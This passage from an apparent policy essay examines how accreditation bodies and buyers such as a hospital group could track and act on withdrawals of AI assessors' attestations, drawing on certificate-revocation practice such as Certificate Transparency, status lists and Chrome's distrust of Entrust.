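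Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, also treat revocation as a matter of managing risk, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how often to check. Let *k* be the cost of a check, *w* the expected number of withdrawals a year, *h* the daily harm from relying on a withdrawn attestation, and *a* the number of days between checks. A withdrawal goes unnoticed for *a*/2 days on average, so the yearly cost is:

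365*k*/*a* + *w* × *h* × *a*/2

This is lowest when *a* = √(730*k* ÷ (*w* × *h*)). Suppose a check costs £20 and the chance of a withdrawal is 2% a year. If the daily harm is £10,000, as it might be for a diagnostic assistant, the hospital group should check about every 8.5 days. If it is £100, as it might be for software that drafts letters, checking about every 85 days is enough.

Rivest's argument is weaker for hospitals than for badge-checkers, because much of the harm from a bad diagnostic assistant would fall on patients. A hospital group that considered only the harm to itself would check too rarely. This is a reason for a health regulator to set a minimum frequency for checks, while leaving hospitals free to check more often.

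### A public log with reasons

Certificate Transparency is the system of public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* explains that such a system can ensure that everyone sees the same list, which makes it possible in principle to detect a certificate that a CA should not have issued, though someone still has to check the logs for it.

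Cross-signs are hard to find in the existing logs because the certificates for one key may be in different logs. Hiller and colleagues therefore want separate logs for CA certificates only. The counterpart for AI would be a log of which bodies recognise each assessor. It would be tiny by comparison, and most of the information is already public in separate registers.

Hiller and colleagues also want every cross-sign to include a machine-readable reason. If the reason was to help a new CA get started, the issuer would have to stop renewing the cross-sign once the intended root stores had accepted the CA. If it was to provide a spare path for old devices, software with an up-to-date root store could ignore the cross-sign.

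For an assessor, the most useful reason would be how the recognising body reached its decision. The American body may have examined the assessor itself, or it may have accepted the British body's word. Either way, the list of recognised assessors would look the same, but the hospital group gets a second opinion only if the American body did its own examination.

Hiller and colleagues also say that CAs should have to explain inconsistent revocations. In the hospital group's case, the American body could be required to publish, within 30 days, whether it had reviewed the British evidence and why it still recognised the assessor. Buyers could then tell whether the body had considered the evidence and disagreed, or didn't know about it. Preparing the explanation would take staff time and legal advice, and a body might keep it vague to avoid trouble, but a missing explanation would at least be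 easy to spot.

### When a withdrawal should cascade

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem with permissions. The owner of a file may let someone read it and pass the permission on to others. If the owner later revokes that person's permission, the system needs a rule for whether people further down the chain keep theirs. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, think this should depend on why the permission was revoked. It makes sense to keep the permissions an employee granted if the employee has moved to another job, but to delete them if the employee has abused the system.

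Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified revocations by three properties, which also show how differently UKAS and Chrome act.

| Property | UKAS withdraws an accreditation | Chrome blocks a CA's key |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation: does it affect people further down the chain? | Correctly issued certificates stand | Every certificate below the key fails |
| Dominance: does it override permission from others? | Other bodies' accreditations stand | Cross-signs from other CAs fail |
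| Resilience: does it prevent someone else from restoring the permission? | Another body can accredit the assessor | New cross-signs for the key also fail |

UKAS could not simply copy Chrome, because it has no authority over ANAB. But it might reasonably override a body that had relied on UKAS's judgement. Under the test in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014), someone's right to pass on a permission is independent of the revoker if an active chain runs from the owner to that person without passing through the revoker.

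AI audits have no single owner of this kind, but the hospital group can put itself at the start of the chain, since it decides whom to believe. If the American body examined the assessor itself, the chain is:

Hospital group → American body → assessor

This does not pass through the British body, so the recognition is independent. If the American body only accepted the British decision, the chain is:

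Hospital group → American body → British body → assessor

Here the British withdrawal should end the American recognition as well.

Cramer and Casini also found a problem with revoking by deletion. Suppose Alice gives Bob a permission and gives Carol the power to revoke permissions. Carol deletes Bob's permission. Alice then discovers Carol is untrustworthy and takes away her power to revoke, but Bob still has no permission until someone grants it again. Cramer and Casini would record Carol's revocation as a separate negative entry, which could lapse when Carol lost the power to make it. An accreditation body could similarly publish a dated notice of withdrawal instead of removing a name from a list. A successful appeal would cancel the notice but leave the history visible.

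### Limits on how far recognition may pass

Negative entries can make it hard to work out who still has permission. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, by Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, studies entries that block permission from anyone who depends on the person revoking it. It proves that deciding who still has access is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for every large network.

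Limiting chain length makes the problem easier. With *n* participants and at most *m* links in a chain, the work grows roughly as *n*ᵐ. For 100 participants, that is roughly a million steps with three links and a trillion with six. If the participants form a tree, in which each has only one superior, the work grows as *n*², or about 10,000 steps for the same 100 participants. Accreditation networks are probably small enough for a computer to manage without a limit, but a purchasing officer would struggle with a chain of six organisations.

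Under the rules of Hedberg and colleagues, an organisation can limit the length of the chain below it, and the limit applies to everyone further down. Hedberg explained in reply to De Marco's *max_path_length review* that an organisation lower in the chain does not cancel this limit by setting none of its own. A hospital group could use the same rule to accept only assessors that UKAS or its direct partners accredit directly.

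The cost would fall mainly on assessors in countries with few direct partners, because they would have to pay for another accreditation. Desai warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller AI developers, and this kind of limit would add to that expense if assessors passed on the fees.

### Machine-readable status lists

Software can check for withdrawals much more often than a purchasing officer can, but it needs a list it can read. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes a format for such a list. Each credential has a numbered position in a long string of ones and zeros, where a one can mean that the issuer has revoked it. The usual list has 131,072 positions and takes up 16 KB, or a few hundred bytes when compressed if it contains only a handful of revocations. Because everyone downloads the same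 list, the publisher learns little about which credential someone is checking.

Under the standard, revocation is permanent and suspension is reversible. An issuer can also define its own messages, such as "pending review", and link to an explanation. Another organisation may keep the list for the issuer. An accreditation body could therefore keep the list for its assessors from the start and revoke bad certificates even if an assessor had gone bankrupt or refused to cooperate.

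Longley and colleagues point out that a status applies to the digital credential and not necessarily to what it represents. A university might revoke a digital diploma because of a fault in its signing system, even though the graduate still has the degree. An AI attestation could likewise be revoked because of a faulty signature even though the audit was sound, which is one more reason to publish an explanation for the revocation.

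*Token Status List (TSL)* (Bormann, 2026) describes another format for status lists, which was still a draft in June 2026. Publishing a list takes little work in either format. Connecting it to every buyer's purchasing system would take more, and having two formats could add to that work.

### Distrust from a cut-off date

A browser can stop trusting a CA's new certificates while continuing to accept its old ones. Chrome does this with a rule called SCTNotAfter, which Adrian (2025) explains in *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors*. When a CA submits a certificate to a public log, the log returns a signed timestamp. For a distrusted CA, Chrome accepts a website's certificate only if at least one of its timestamps is from before a cut-off date. The CA can backdate the certificate, as WoSign did, but it does not control the log's timestamp.

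Chrome has used this rule against the CAs GLOBALTRUST and Entrust. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google said it distrusted Entrust because of six years of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and too little measurable progress. It set the cut-off at the end of 11 November 2024. Certificates could last at most 398 days, so all those issued before the cut-off would have expired by mid-December 2025.

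Google was concerned about whether Entrust would do its job properly in future. It had not accused Entrust of issuing certificates to impostors, so there was little reason to break websites that already had sound certificates. Their owners could move to another CA when they next renewed. Adrian reports that neither distrust led to unexpected warnings for users.

Google acknowledged that a website could get a new Entrust certificate just before the cut-off and so delay the effect by up to a full certificate term. An AI auditor's clients could do the same, so an accreditation body might set the cut-off on the day of the announcement or limit how long last-minute certificates remain valid.

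Cut-off dates can also be lost when other programs copy a root store. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, Ayer (2024) points out that many programs copy Mozilla's roots into a simple file that has no standard place for a cut-off date. Most of these programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject the old ones that Mozilla meant to keep trusting. Mozilla's rule also relied on the date in the certificate, and Firefox did not yet require public logging. Ayer would have preferred to reject any certificate that expired after 2 January 2026, because software could apply that rule without knowing when a certificate was really issued.

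A hospital group's spreadsheet of approved auditors could lose a withdrawal's cut-off date if it lists each auditor only as "approved" or "not approved". The accreditation body should therefore put the date in the machine-readable record as well as in its announcement.

A future cut-off date would suit an auditor that files reports late or keeps poor records but whose findings have held up. If the auditor became unreliable on a known date, the cut-off should be just before that date. Adrian recommends this for a CA whose key has leaked, so that certificates issued before the leak stay valid until they expire.

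Fraud calls for looking back further, because the first fraudulent report someone finds may not be the first one the auditor wrote. Suppose that 5% of an auditor's older reports are fraudulent. A random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 21% of the time, and reducing that chance to below 5% would take a sample of 59. Repeating 59 audits at $300,000 each would cost $17.7 million, so investigators would probably begin with the auditor's working papers. Until they finished, buyers would have little basis for choosing a cut-off.

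### A sample record and a way to check it

No AI audit scheme appears to combine all of these remedies yet. A record that did might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Attestation | Number 14 of 2027 |
| Assessor | Identifier 5501, lead auditor 212 |
| Product | The software company's diagnostic assistant, version 4.2 |
| Examined | Accuracy on adult chest X-rays |
| Left out | Children's X-rays and resistance to cyberattacks |
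| Date in the public log | 10 February 2027 |
| Guaranteed until | 10 March 2027 |
| Expected to hold until | 10 February 2028 |
| Ends early if | The company changes the underlying model |
| Recognition | British body and American body, each after its own examination |
| Status | Position 48,213 in the British body's list |

The British body would also publish notices of withdrawal. Each would give the assessor's identifier, the kind of work affected, the reason and the date from which buyers should doubt the assessor's work. The hospital group could then check an attestation as follows:

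1. Verify the signature and find the record in the public log. Use the log's date, not the assessor's.
2. Compare the version and scope with the product and its intended use, and check that nothing has ended the attestation early.
3. Look up the attestation's status. Reject it if it has been revoked, and wait if there is a suspension.
4. Search for notices of withdrawal from every body that has recognised the assessor.
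5. If the reason is fraud, reject all of the assessor's work unless another assessor has repeated it. If it is a lapse of competence, reject work from the date of the lapse onwards. If it is a commercial dispute, continue.
6. Find a current recognition link that covers this kind of work and is independent of the body that withdrew.
7. Check that all this evidence is recent enough for the hospital group's own rules.

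A browser can stop at the first path that works, whereas this procedure looks for bad news before it accepts a surviving link.

Suppose the assessor also signed an attestation for version 4.3 on 20 June 2027. The British body withdraws its recognition on 1 September, the American body does not, and the hospital group checks both attestations the next day. Neither product has changed, and all the evidence is recent enough.

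| Reason for the withdrawal | Attestation of 10 February | Attestation of 20 June |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud: the assessor invented test results, and nobody knows when this began | Rejected until another assessor repeats the work | Rejected until another assessor repeats the work |
| Lapse of competence: the technical staff left on 1 May | Accepted | Rejected |
| Commercial dispute: the assessor refused to pay a higher fee | Accepted | Accepted |

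If the hospital group looked only for a surviving recognition link, it would accept the attestations in all six cases. Rejecting everything after any withdrawal would rule out all six, including the three it has no particular reason to doubt.

The dispute would end differently if the American body had relied only on the British body's word. The attestations would then fail at step 6, even though nobody had questioned the work. A short grace period would give the assessor time to find another accreditation body.

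The procedure also depends on knowing the true reason an assessor left. A register like ANAB's may not give that reason if the assessor resigned while under investigation, so each notice should state whether an investigation was open at the time.

### Wrongful withdrawals

A system that spreads withdrawals quickly will also spread mistaken ones quickly. If the British body wrongly accused a good assessor of fraud, every hospital following the procedure above would reject the assessor's work, even if the American body disagreed. A developer that wanted to silence a critical assessor would need to persuade only one of the bodies.

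One protection is to require agreement from several bodies. If three bodies made independent mistakes at the same rates as the two in the earlier comparison, a buyer that followed the majority would reject a good assessor about 3% of the time and accept a bad one about 10% of the time. This balances the two errors better than either rule for two bodies did, but many assessors don't have three accreditations, and a majority decision takes longer to reach.

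A buyer could also treat an assessor accused of fraud as suspended until the other bodies had reviewed the evidence. The hospital group would buy nothing new on the basis of the assessor's attestations, and the assessor would recover its standing if the accusation proved false. Even a suspension could ruin a small assessor, so the review would need a deadline.

Some failures deserve a milder response than full distrust. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* argues that root stores can take other steps before distrusting a CA that revokes certificates late. Its example is Let's Encrypt, whose failure to revoke some certificates led to ACME Renewal Information, which lets a CA tell websites when to renew. An accreditation body could similarly narrow an assessor's scope or require a second signature on the assessor's reports.

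### Power over the list

Whoever keeps a status list that all buyers follow could destroy an assessor's business by changing one entry. A government or a large AI developer might also pressure the keeper.

Separating the roles would reduce this danger. Accreditation bodies would decide on withdrawals and sign the notices, and the list keeper would only publish them. A public log would make it hard to change an entry secretly, and several organisations could keep copies.

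Buyers should also be able to overrule the list. Google lets companies keep using Entrust certificates on their own networks if they install Entrust's root themselves. A hospital group could likewise keep accepting an assessor after examining its work. Overrides would weaken the withdrawal if they became routine, so each should have an expiry date and a named approver.

### Confidential information

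UKAS's confidentiality agreements prevent it from publishing its reasons for a sanction, so steps 4 and 5 would not work under its present rules. Accreditation bodies would need new contracts that allow them to publish at least the broad category of reason, such as fraud or a lapse of competence. They would also need good evidence before citing fraud, since the assessor might sue.

The details could stay private. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators see the full version. A log could also hold only an attestation's fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the file but does not reveal its contents. The hospital group could check its own copy against the fingerprint, and competitors would not learn about a product before its release.

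### When a check gets no answer

If the status list were unavailable, the hospital group would have to choose, as a browser does, between failing open and failing closed, but it could choose differently for new purchases and products already in use. A purchase can usually wait a few days, so it should not go ahead until the check succeeds. A product in use could continue on the last stored status for a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, after which a doctor responsible for safety would decide whether to keep it running. A confirmed revocation for fraud should prompt that decision the same day, with staff ready to take over the work if the doctor switches the product off.
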